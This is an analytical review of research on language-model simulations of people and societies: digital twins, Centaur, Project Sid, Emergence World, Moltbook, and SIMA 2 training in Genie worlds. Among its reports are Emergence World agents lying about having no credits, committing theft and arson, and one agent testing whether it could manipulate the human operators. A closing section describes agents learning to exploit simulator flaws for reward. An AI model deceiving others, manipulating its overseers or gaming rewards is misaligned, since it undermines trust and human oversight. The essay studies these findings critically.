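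The twins were also much more alike than the people. Nearly half the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the human panel. The twins' overall support for legal abortion was about right, at 62% compared with 60%, but none wanted it to be illegal in all cases, while 11% of Americans do. In Peng's studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

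Predicting each person as accurately as possible can make a simulated population less varied than the real one, and restoring the variety can make the individual predictions less accurate. Suppose that 70% of people with a certain profile would answer A and 30% would answer B. Always predicting A is right 70% of the time, but nobody in the simulated population answers B. Predicting A for a random 70% of them and B for the rest restores the variety but is right only 58% of the time.

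The simulations were less accurate for some groups than for others. Pew Research Center found an average error of 16 points for Republicans and 14 for Democrats, and of 15 points for Black adults and 12.5 for white adults. Peng's digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Richer information about each person may reduce these differences. When Park and colleagues added interviews and survey answers, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst predicted political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points. Those groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers, so there may have been little bias left to remove on that measure.

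### Answers that came after the training data

A model might also predict a study's results because its training data included them. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new one.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that memory isn't the whole explanation. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, they used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The two were highly correlated, even for studies not yet published or posted online when the model's training data ended. GPT-4 did about as well as the combined forecasts of a group of people. But it exaggerated the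 effects, by a factor of around two according to Bickley, an economist who reviewed the study.

This doesn't contradict Peng's results, because predicting which of two messages will persuade more people is much easier than predicting which people a message will persuade. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested simulations of members of LISS, a Dutch survey panel, at both the group and individual levels. They built the simulations from people's answers before 2023 and compared them with the same people's answers from after the model's training data ended. The personal histories brought the overall spread of answers closer to the real one, especially on stable subjects such as values, but the simulations' ability to predict individuals' answers was still limited.

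Opinions that change are even harder to simulate. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), President Trump's approval rating fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, but the rating among the simulated twins was 46% both times. Most of the error was in simulating Republicans, some of whom had changed their minds.

### Models trained on human choices

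All of these twins use general-purpose models, but researchers can also train a model specifically to predict people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They described each experiment in ordinary English, including what the participant saw and did at every step, and trained the model to predict the participant's next choice.

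Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted these people's choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments that allowed the comparison. It assigned a typical probability of 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. These percentages are converted from the researchers' logarithmic scale. Centaur also still worked when the experimenters changed a task's story, such as from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a task with two.

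But Centaur is not human-like in every respect. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers found it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than twins built on GPT, possibly because Centaur's underlying Llama model was weaker.

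Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur without the information needed to understand the task. In four experiments, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models after the researchers deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose the letter J. In two of the four, it did so even when given only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

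The false instruction is a doubtful test, because Centaur is meant to predict what a person did. If the record shows somebody who keeps choosing other letters, a good predictor should ignore the instruction to choose J. The other conditions are more damaging, because they show that a model can outperform the specialised models without understanding the task at all. They don't prove that Centaur fails to understand instructions, and its predictions were better when it had them.

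### Predicting a person and having that person's abilities

A system that did well on all these tests would be good at predicting people, which is a cognitive skill. Burnell and colleagues include social cognition among their ten faculties. But it might not be able to do what those people do. Suppose one of the 1,052 participants is a nurse. Her agent might predict all her answers about religion, taxes and job satisfaction without being able to work out the right dose of a drug. Park compares the agents to a good friend who can guess what someone would say. A friend like that could probably guess the nurse's answers without knowing how to do her job.

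A very capable system can be a poor imitation of a person, because knowledge that would raise its score on an ability test can make it less like the person it simulates. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), only 52% of Americans knew that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, but 98% of the simulated twins answered correctly, even though their prompt stated that it was realistic not to know some things.

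This also seems to be a lack of ability, since a good actor who knows the answer can play somebody who doesn't. But it's unclear how much of this ability to expect from the agents. Many people would also do badly if they had to read a stranger's interview and predict 177 survey answers, so we would need to compare the agents with people doing the same task before claiming that they fall short of human ability at it.

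A better argument for connecting fidelity with general intelligence is that predicting people well requires a rich model of how they think. Binz and colleagues regard a model that can predict behaviour in many settings as a first step towards a unified theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, replies that Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Whether or not Centaur explains anything about the mind, some behaviour is impossible to predict without doing similar mental work. If Anna, the party host, has to add up a catering bill, you can't reliably predict her total unless you can add it up yourself and know where she tends to make mistakes. A system that could predict everything she would say or write, in any situation, could do all the mental work she can, by producing the predicted words.

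This argument is sound, but it applies only when predicting the behaviour takes ability. The GSS questions have fewer than four possible answers on average, and a few facts about somebody's age and politics are enough to predict most of the answers correctly. Centaur faced a harder test in a logical reasoning experiment with questions based on the American law school admission exam. Its extra training had included no similar experiments. It gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama. If the questions kept the exam's usual five options, giving each option a 20% probability would have worked slightly better.

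## Simulated societies left to run

A simulation of one person leaves out most of what people do in groups, such as dividing up work, making rules and passing on beliefs. Smallville was too small and brief to show much of that either. Later projects ran more agents or ran for longer, and often described the results as emergent behaviour. Outsiders can check that description for two of the best-known experiments, because the companies behind them published the instructions they gave their agents.

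### A civilisation in Minecraft

In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) ran groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. The researchers worked at Altera, an AI company that wanted agents that could live alongside people. They called progress within a civilisation the ultimate benchmark of an agent's ability.

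Each agent had ten modules that ran at the same time but at different speeds. Small, fast neural networks handled reflexes, while a language model worked out goals more slowly. The modules shared a record of the agent's current state, but they could still contradict one another. Suppose Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Her talking module might reply "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her off exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. To prevent this, Altera used a central module, the cognitive controller, which received a filtered summary of the agent's state, made one high-level decision and passed it to the other modules, so that Abby's words and actions followed from the same decision.

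Agents that used GPT-4o and worked alone collected an average of 17 different kinds of item in 30 minutes. The best agents collected 30 to 40 kinds, which Ahn and colleagues compare to the performance of a person with some Minecraft experience, though they report no human baseline.

To see whether agents would divide up work, the researchers put 30 of them in a village for 20 minutes. All had the same personality, the same goal of creating an efficient village, and the same memories of where to find the farmland, the forest and the mine. Every few seconds the software showed the language model what the other agents were doing and asked it for a personal goal. Afterwards, GPT-4o read each agent's goals, five at a time, and gave the agent a role, such as farmer, guard or engineer. These roles matched what the agents did, since guards made fences and farmers gathered seeds. When the researchers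 removed the module that kept track of other agents, the roles became much more alike and did not last.

That comparison, with three runs of each version, is good evidence that the division of labour depended on the agents' awareness of one another. Nobody had assigned the jobs, but the prompt did include an instruction to keep the current goal until it was accomplished, which would help any role last. The kinds of roles also came from the prompt. Scouts and strategists appeared only in villages whose goal was to create a military society, and curators only in those whose goal was to create an artistic one.

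In the tax experiment, a law required 25 agents to put 20% of their possessions into community chests every two minutes, and on average they did. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxes. Halfway through, everyone commented on the law, an election manager turned the comments into amendments, and the 25 taxpayers voted on them. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. Pro-tax campaigners pushed payments up. When the researchers left the law unchanged despite the comments, payments stayed the same, so the agents were responding to the law and not just to the campaign.

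The new rate came from Altera, whose description of Thorin, an anti-tax campaigner, includes the opinion that taxes should be around 5–10%. Campaigners could also comment on the law, so his figure could get onto the ballot before he had persuaded anyone. Voters still had to approve it. The pattern held over four runs of each version. The experiment shows that agents can follow a written rule and adopt a change suggested to them, but not that they can invent a tax system.

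In the religion experiment, Ahn and colleagues spread 500 agents across six towns and the countryside between them. Twenty were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and their descriptions made them determined to convert others. An agent who said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" counted as a direct convert, and one who said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" counted as an indirect convert. Both groups were still growing after two hours.

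The count of converts could not fall, because the researchers never removed anyone from it. Even an agent who mentioned the Spaghetti Monster only to reject it would have counted as a direct convert for the rest of the run. The experiment therefore tracks how words spread between towns and provides little evidence about belief. It was also run only once. Simulations with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the game server and left some agents unresponsive, so the published results on culture cover at most 500 agents.

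### Ten agents and fifteen days

Emergence AI, an enterprise AI startup (Fortune, 2026), tried fewer agents for much longer. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) set up five copies of a virtual town with more than 40 locations, live news and New York's weather. Each copy had ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. The agents could choose from more than 120 actions, called tools, such as voting, writing a blog post, hugging someone or setting fire to a building. All five towns had the same roles, starting constitution and prohibitions on violence, theft and arson.

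Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting recent achievements to the others, who voted on which agents should receive grants. Agents could also change the constitution or remove an agent if 70% approved.

In each of four towns, a different model ran all ten agents, and in the fifth the agents ran on a mixture of the four models. The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's web report, *Emergence World*, and the other columns come from the paper.

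| Model | Crimes | Alive at the end | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed false claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 | 15 | 7 |

Agents could die only by running out of energy or by losing a vote, so the punches in the Grok row didn't kill anyone directly. Theft may have hastened some deaths, because a thief took all of the victim's credits, up to ten, and the victim then had nothing to recharge with. The GPT-5 Mini agents obeyed the law almost perfectly but died through an elementary failure of competence. They didn't take the actions that would have kept them alive, even though their prompts included a warning in capital letters that they would die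 at zero energy.

The Claude town was orderly, but its agents sometimes lied to their neighbours, saying that they had no credits left and would soon shut down when the town's ledger showed credits in their accounts. The count of 18 such cases slightly overstates the problem, because one lie told to five neighbours counted five times. The agents also cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and approved them 98% of the time, although the prompt asked them not to vote for everything.

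Emergence AI compared Sonnet, the middle tier of Anthropic's range, with three models that are lighter, cheaper versions of their makers' main models. The Grok variant in the single-model town also did not reason before answering. Akkil and colleagues chose the models partly for cost and warn against treating the results as a ranking. Some of the Claude town's success may reflect a more capable model. The published counts are also inconsistent, as the paper's breakdown by agent gives 237 violations for the mixed town rather than 352.

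### What the instructions already contained

Emergence AI's prompt gave every agent a need for influence and listed ways to satisfy it, including writing good blog posts, getting proposals accepted, and asserting social dominance by punching or intimidating others. In the next sentence, it described physical violence as criminal. Emergence AI described using the arson tool as an extreme criminal act, only for a character driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues say they included such tools to create moral dilemmas.

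The designers gave Anchor, the town's conflict mediator, the job of creating conflict, including through physical confrontation, because "complacency is the enemy". On the first day in the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor hit back with a line about punching "the complacency out". Nobody scripted this exchange, but the designers had made punching possible and had supplied both the motive and the word "complacency".

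The agents' more admirable behaviour also has visible sources in their instructions. On the first day in the Claude town, an agent called Flora proposed a tax on inaction, but its role description already called for taxes, penalties and an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. In the mixed town, Lovely, an agent running on Claude, published a statistical study of the town with four predictions and built a monument to the dead. Akkil and colleagues present the study as part of a research programme that two agents organised themselves, but the shared prompt described science as the richest calling in the town, and Lovely's role was to be the city's memory.

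Emergence AI also reports that Mira, a behaviour analyst, began testing whether posts on the town billboard could manipulate the human operators, without being explicitly programmed to do so. Mira's role was to run social experiments, and the prompt for all agents included a promise of secrets to uncover in the town "and beyond". Choosing the operators as subjects still went further than anything in the instructions, so this behaviour is more plausibly emergent than the tax.

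Every town had the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain why the towns turned out so differently. The Anchor threw punches in the Grok town but none in the Claude town. The prompts made violence possible and gave agents a reason for it, but whether they became violent depended largely on the model. This difference may not be an effect of living in a society, though, and if each Claude agent would have been peaceful anywhere, we learn nothing new from simulating ten of them together.

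The mixed town is a better place to look for a group effect. Kade, who ran on Claude, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. A simpler explanation is that Kade was retaliating. Flora, who ran on Gemini in this town, had twice burned down Kade's home, and Kade then threatened Flora once and robbed Flora twice. Nobody committed arson in the Claude town, so Kade had nothing to avenge there. The difference could also be due to chance. Even if Kade's rate of violations had been the same in both towns, there would have been about a one in four chance of seeing none in the shorter record.

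Grok's agents changed more, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Better-behaved neighbours could have calmed them, but the comparison also reflects a change of roles, because Grok ran only three of the ten roles in the mixed town and Anchor was not among them.

It is harder to rule out that the agents were drawing on stories in their training data. Language models are trained on many texts about feuds, constitutions and founding myths, and about robots that contemplate their own end. When Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal, she described it in her diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence", a line that could come from science fiction. One simple check would be to give a single model the ten role descriptions and have it write the history of the town. If the result resembled what the ten agents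 did, the interaction between them would have added little.

Emergence AI ran each set-up several times and says the overall pattern was the same each time. But it published the figures for only one run per town, so readers cannot tell whether the 683 crimes in Gemini's town were typical of that set-up or unusually high.

### Moltbook

Moltbook was a much bigger and less controlled experiment. It opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, and more than 150,000 had registered within three days. Agents discussed their own consciousness, posted manifestos against humanity and founded a religion about crustaceans. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

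Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that runs an agent on its owner's computer. At regular intervals, the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook and followed it by looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The owner could also tell the agent what to write. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, and a fault in the site let outsiders post under any agent's name.

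Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how much of the activity people had directed. An agent following its checklist should post at fairly regular intervals unless people interrupt it at odd times. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

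Li also traced six viral phenomena, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. One of them, agents' habit of writing about "my human", echoed a suggestion in Moltbook's instructions. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments, nearly all on a single day and often within seconds of each other.

The percentages are less reliable than they look because Moltbook changed its checklist in the middle of Li's two weeks of data. On 5 February, it went from one visit every four hours to one every thirty minutes. An agent that posted at every visit for six days before the change and five days after it would score about 1.2, so Li would classify it as human-influenced even though no human had interfered.

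Li's paper also contradicts itself on its main check of the method. After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li concludes that agents with people behind them came back first. Elsewhere, Li explains a high share of regular posters after the restart by saying that automated agents needed no reconnecting and came back first. Wiz's figure and the four busy accounts still show that people shaped much of what happened on Moltbook, but the exact share is unknown.

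*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the agents formed a society at all, using 1.3 million posts collected over 40 days. It found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started, and that the travel community contained nothing about travel. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

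Much of this came from the checklist, which for the first month had no step for agents to read replies to their own posts. When Moltbook rewrote it around 1 March and added a line telling agents not to post just because it had been a while, daily posts fell by 48%. The agents also had no lasting memory between sessions, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about what better-equipped agents would do, but it does show that putting a huge number of language models in one place is not enough to produce a community.

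De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) take a more favourable view in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. In over 4 million posts, they found many of the statistical patterns of human forums, such as a few very popular posts among many ignored ones, and attention that fades with time. The two studies are compatible because these patterns don't require agents to hold a conversation. Very simple processes can produce them, for instance if each new reader is more likely to see posts that are already popular.

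### What would make a simulated society valid

In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that researchers tend to check whether simulated people sound realistic and then draw conclusions about how societies work. An agent can give a convincing speech as a voter without responding to a tax cut as a voter would. Outcomes also depend on seemingly technical choices about who acts first, who sees which message, and what everybody knows at the start. Moltbook's checklist illustrates how much these choices can matter.

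They recommend changing one part of the simulation at a time, repeating each version with different random seeds and reworded prompts, and reporting the whole spread of results. Altera did some of this when it left the tax law unchanged or removed modules. Emergence AI varied only the models. An obvious next experiment would be to delete the words about punching from the line on influence, rerun the simulation with Gemini, and compare the number of crimes with the original 683.

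Li and Tao argue that even perfect individuals would behave unrealistically in an unrealistic environment. They make this argument against the view that sufficiently realistic individuals would produce a realistic society by themselves. Simulated individuals aren't realistic yet either. Simulated survey respondents vary much less than real ones, so a society made of them would start with too few dissenters.

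The criticism applies mainly to simulations meant for learning about people. Emergence World is about how AI agents behave among themselves, so its agents don't have to resemble people. They do need to behave consistently when the experimenters reword the prompt, and nobody has published a test of whether they do. It is also unclear whether agents would treat real property as they treat a virtual library.

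### Whether a society could become more intelligent than its members

A more ambitious reason to simulate societies is that agents might learn from each other as people do. Human beings are capable largely because each generation copies what worked and adds to it. Someone who grew up alone would not invent writing, algebra or antibiotics, and most people who use them could not have invented them either. If agents could build on each other's work in this way, a population of them might become far more capable than any one agent was at the start, without any more human text to learn from. Rivals can also set each other harder problems as they improve. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

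For this to work, agents have to retain what they learn, and something has to separate good ideas from bad ones. Training changed AlphaZero after each round of games, and winning showed which moves were good. The language models in Project Sid and Emergence World stayed the same throughout, so their agents could accumulate only notes, laws and tools.

Agents in Emergence World could write new tools and, if a vote passed, share them with the whole town. Across all five towns they added only two, using one six times and the other three times. The Claude town, meanwhile, passed 32 new constitutional articles. The simulation rewarded both passing laws about progress and making progress, although passing laws is much easier.

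Agents on Moltbook apparently learned from one another in a limited way. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research that found they drifted from their assigned roles towards the kind of content that attracted upvotes. This kind of social learning selects for popularity, so a population could become very good at pleasing its members without discovering anything true.

Ahn and colleagues also point out that their agents' models had learned from human writing, so a simulation could not show democracy or money arising from nothing. These societies therefore can't be used to study how institutions first began. This is a weaker objection to the idea that agents could build on what they inherit, since every human generation also starts with its ancestors' knowledge.

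A convincing result would be a society whose members solve problems that the same number of agents, with the same computing power, could not solve separately. Ahn and colleagues ran 49 agents in Minecraft for four hours, starting them too far apart to meet. The agents' combined collection levelled off at about 320 kinds of item, a third of those in the game. Ahn and colleagues did not report a matching run in which the 49 could trade and teach one another.

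## Simulated worlds as training grounds

Project Sid and Emergence World left their agents' language models unchanged, but researchers can also use a simulation to train such models. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. With enough practice, the agent can learn skills that nobody demonstrated.

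### The argument for unlimited practice

The case for simulated training as a route to AGI starts with the idea that some abilities can be learned only by acting. Someone could read every book about cycling and still fall off a bicycle. Language models have learned mainly from text and images made by people, so they may lack abilities of this kind. *SIMA 2*, from Google DeepMind's SIMA team, reports some evidence of this. The team gave two Gemini models instructions to carry out in ten simulated 3D environments, seven of them commercial video games. The small Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, even though the team had put considerable work into the prompts. Either model could probably have explained how to chop down a tree in a game, though. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may do much better.

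Real-world experience is slow and expensive to collect, whereas thousands of copies of an agent can practise in a simulation at once. Training is then limited by the number of simulated worlds, because people have to build each game by hand. An agent that practises in only a few games may just learn their maps and menus.

A world model could remove that limit by generating a new environment from a one-sentence description. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) call world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because agents could train in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* links this idea to David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposal that AI research rely less on fixed collections of human data and more on agents' own experience, which is how AlphaZero became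 superhuman at chess.

However, chess has exact rules and a clear winner. The argument works in open-ended worlds only if practice in one world helps in the next, and if something can score the agent's attempts correctly without rules that define success.

### From one game to many

Game-playing agents became superhuman by specialising. MIT Technology Review's *Having mastered Space Invaders, chess, and Go, AI tackles video soccer* lists DeepMind's successes in Atari games such as Pong, in the strategy game StarCraft, and in Go, where AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest players in 2016. But an agent that had mastered Go could not play Pong. According to the SIMA team, agents trained from scratch largely failed outside the settings they had practised in.

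Researchers responded partly by generating the practice tasks as well. A 2019 system called POET produced new environments alongside agents that could handle them, and later projects used language models to suggest tasks that were new, interesting and just within the agent's ability. The difficulty has to be about right because an agent has little left to improve on tasks it always completes, and if it fails every attempt it has no success to learn from.

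In March 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that it was shifting its focus from individual games to a general agent that follows instructions. The agent, SIMA 1, learned more than 600 basic skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, across several games. Its developers judged it by whether it followed instructions, not by its game score. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, says in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded. He calls playing in real time using only the images on screen "hard mode".

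### How SIMA 2 learned to play

Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025 as "a significant step in the direction of" AGI. The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite with further training. The SIMA team chose a small model because a slow one could not keep up with a game that keeps running while the agent chooses a move. The games in ARC-AGI-3 pause until the agent moves.

SIMA 2 receives an instruction and the same picture a player would see, and has no access to the game's internal data. It outputs text, which ordinary software converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. The same interface therefore works in any game a person can play with a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 can also output private reasoning and messages to the user.

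The training had several stages:

1. **Imitating people.** Most of the data came from recordings of human players. Some players described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out, so that the words really did cause the actions. The team cut the recordings into short stretches with one instruction each.
2. **Adding reasoning.** Recordings of play contain no thoughts, so the team had Gemini Pro write plausible reasoning and dialogue for a small set of good examples. SIMA 2 learned from these to connect an instruction, a line of reasoning and an action.
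3. **Reinforcement learning.** The agent practised tasks that each consisted of a saved point in a game, an instruction and a way to check success. People suggested most of the tasks after exploring the game from that point.

The team also kept some of Gemini's ordinary training data in the mixture to preserve the model's other abilities. This helped SIMA 2 follow unusual instructions. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it identified the red one. It also followed instructions in French, German and Chinese, although all its gameplay training was in English.

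SIMA 2 did lose some ability, however. After the full training, it scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. The SIMA team calls this a minor regression, but the drop in science is noticeable, at least if the goal is a single model that can do everything. The team's alternative is to have Gemini Pro watch the game and occasionally send instructions to SIMA 2, which keeps the stronger model intact. In one demonstration, the two models built a campfire by following a diagram.

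### How close SIMA 2 came to human players

SIMA 2 completed about 65% of its test tasks in the games it had trained on, compared with about 31% for SIMA 1, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind Unveils SIMA 2, a Gemini-Powered Agent*. The SIMA team says SIMA 2 nearly closes the gap with people who had experience of the games. It did best at simple interactions and handling objects, and was further behind people at gathering resources and combat. Hunting a deer in the Viking game Valheim, for example, means creeping up from downwind, attacking quickly and often giving chase.

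The comparison between people and the agent depends partly on the time limits, which were the same for both and only three seconds for some tasks. People often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention at the start, the connection lagged, or the controls were fiddly. Without the limits they did better, especially at combat. The untimed score is a better measure of what people can do, since a person who opens the right menu after five seconds clearly knows how to open it. The timed score is still relevant to jobs where speed matters.

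The choice of practice tasks also limits what the result can show. The SIMA team removed tasks that a person could not finish within a set time, to avoid excessively hard ones. This is sensible for training, since an agent learns little from hopeless attempts, but it left only tasks that people could do fairly quickly. Success at many such tasks is weak evidence that an agent could run a farm for a season or recover from a bad decision made an hour earlier, and the team says that long tasks with many steps remain difficult for the agent.

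Environments an agent hasn't trained in are a better test of generality than those it has. The team kept two games out of training: ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 managed only two of the 50 kinds of task, digging up dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26. SIMA 2 attempted each kind of task from 15 starting points and may have failed from many of them, so this result doesn't mean that it succeeded 52% of the time.

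For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, these players completed about 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial ability in a new game is approaching that of a human beginner.

Gemini's training data is a reason to be careful with this. The internet is full of material about Minecraft, so Gemini was probably trained on far more information about the game than people who had never played it would have. The team chose Minecraft partly to see whether SIMA 2 could use that information. ASKA is a fairer test because it went on sale only in June 2024, although that was still more than a year before SIMA 2 appeared.

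The other reason is that the human beginners improved quickly. The team counted only their first attempts because people worked out a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 has a short memory, since a longer one would slow it down, and its model doesn't change while it plays, so its twentieth attempt will probably be much like its first unless someone retrains it. The baseline therefore compares the agent with people when they are worst at the game, and leaves out their learning efficiency.

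### Practice without human teachers

The SIMA team also tested whether SIMA 2 could improve without human demonstrations, using two more Gemini models. One model set a task that the agent could probably achieve from the current state of the game. SIMA 2 attempted it, and the other model scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team then trained the agent on the scored attempts and repeated the process.

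A simple version of this training, in the game ASKA, used a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 succeeded at less than a quarter of the tasks at first. After several rounds, it passed the threshold for success on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

Beating the human average here doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was more successful than people, because the score also rewards directness. A player who looks at the scenery before picking up the sticks may lose points. The agent had also practised these exact tasks, so ASKA was no longer a held-out environment. The experiment shows that the agent could learn a new game without human demonstrations, but not that what it learned would help in another game.

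In the full version, the task-setting model chose what the agent practised, concentrating on weak skills such as using ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. The improved agent got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. A person told it what to do at each stage, so it had learned to carry out the steps of a plan rather than make one.

### Worlds generated on demand

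Unlike ASKA, a game that people built, Genie 3 generates a world from a text description. Google DeepMind announced it in August 2025. It produces 24 frames a second, and a user or an agent can move around in the world as it appears. Users can also type in events, such as a change in the weather. Genie 3 predicts each frame from the earlier ones and the player's latest action, without the stored three-dimensional map that conventional games use to draw what the player is facing.

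This makes it easy to create a new world but hard to keep it stable, because a mistake in one picture can carry over into the next. A minute of play contains 1,440 pictures. If each had a one in a thousand chance of introducing a lasting error, the minute would have about a 76% chance of containing at least one. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and that the model can refer back to what it showed about a minute earlier. An agent can take only a limited range of actions in these worlds, and the model has trouble simulating several independent characters at once.

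The public version arrived in January 2026 with tighter limits. In *Project Genie*, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) describe sessions of up to 60 seconds and warn that the worlds might not always follow real physics.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, in October 2026. It adds sound and speaking characters, and uses Gemini to plan events and keep the world coherent. It can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Other companies are also building world models. Runway released its second a few months before Genie 4, and the chipmaker AMD bought Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs for $8.2 billion. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* repeats the phrase about a key stepping stone, but lists the training of agents like SIMA among future applications. It also says that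 objects still shift or drift over time and that a session lasts only a few minutes.

The best evidence so far that agents can learn in generated worlds comes from an experiment with SIMA 2 and Genie 3. The SIMA team had the agent practise finding things in generated cities, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then tested it on similar tasks in generated countryside, such as finding a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the countryside tasks too. This is a small but real example of practice in some worlds helping in different ones. The tasks mostly involved finding the way to something, which is one of the easier things to do in a world that lasts a few minutes.

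Genie can therefore generate an unlimited number of worlds, but an agent can train in each one only for a limited time. SIMA 2 could not have spent an hour working towards a shelter in either version of Genie. Because Genie generates worlds in real time, each copy also gives an agent only one hour of experience per hour, so faster learning requires more copies and the computing power to run them.

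### Learning the simulator's mistakes

TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* argues that an agent trained on inaccurate physics may become very good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation. With reinforcement learning, the problem is worse than an occasional wrong lesson, because training favours any behaviour that earns reward, including exploiting flaws in the simulation. For example, if objects sometimes change when they are out of view, an agent that has to get past a locked door might learn to turn away and look back until the door is gone.

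World models may also make tasks too easy. They predict what usually happens next, and in most videos a person who tries to open a jar succeeds. An agent trained in such a model could learn that a vague twisting movement opens jars.

Training in varied worlds should partly discourage agents from exploiting the faults of any one simulator. A trick that works in only one game earns little reward across ten, so an agent that trains in all ten should rely more on methods that work everywhere. This is a good argument for training on SIMA 2's collection of commercial games, which have different faults because different studios built them. The argument is weaker for worlds generated by Genie. A thousand of them may look very different and still share the same faults, because one model produced them all.

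The city and countryside experiment cannot settle this, since Genie 3 generated both. A better test would be to train an agent in Genie and then see whether it had improved in an ordinary game, where objects such as doors stay in place. SIMA 2's team showed transfer in the opposite direction, from ordinary games to Genie. More accurate world models will help, and TechRadar accepts that Genie 4 could reduce the problem. An agent can also learn something useful in an imperfect simulator, provided that its makers check the result elsewhere, and the hardest check is whether the skill works on a robot.

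### Rewarding the wrong thing

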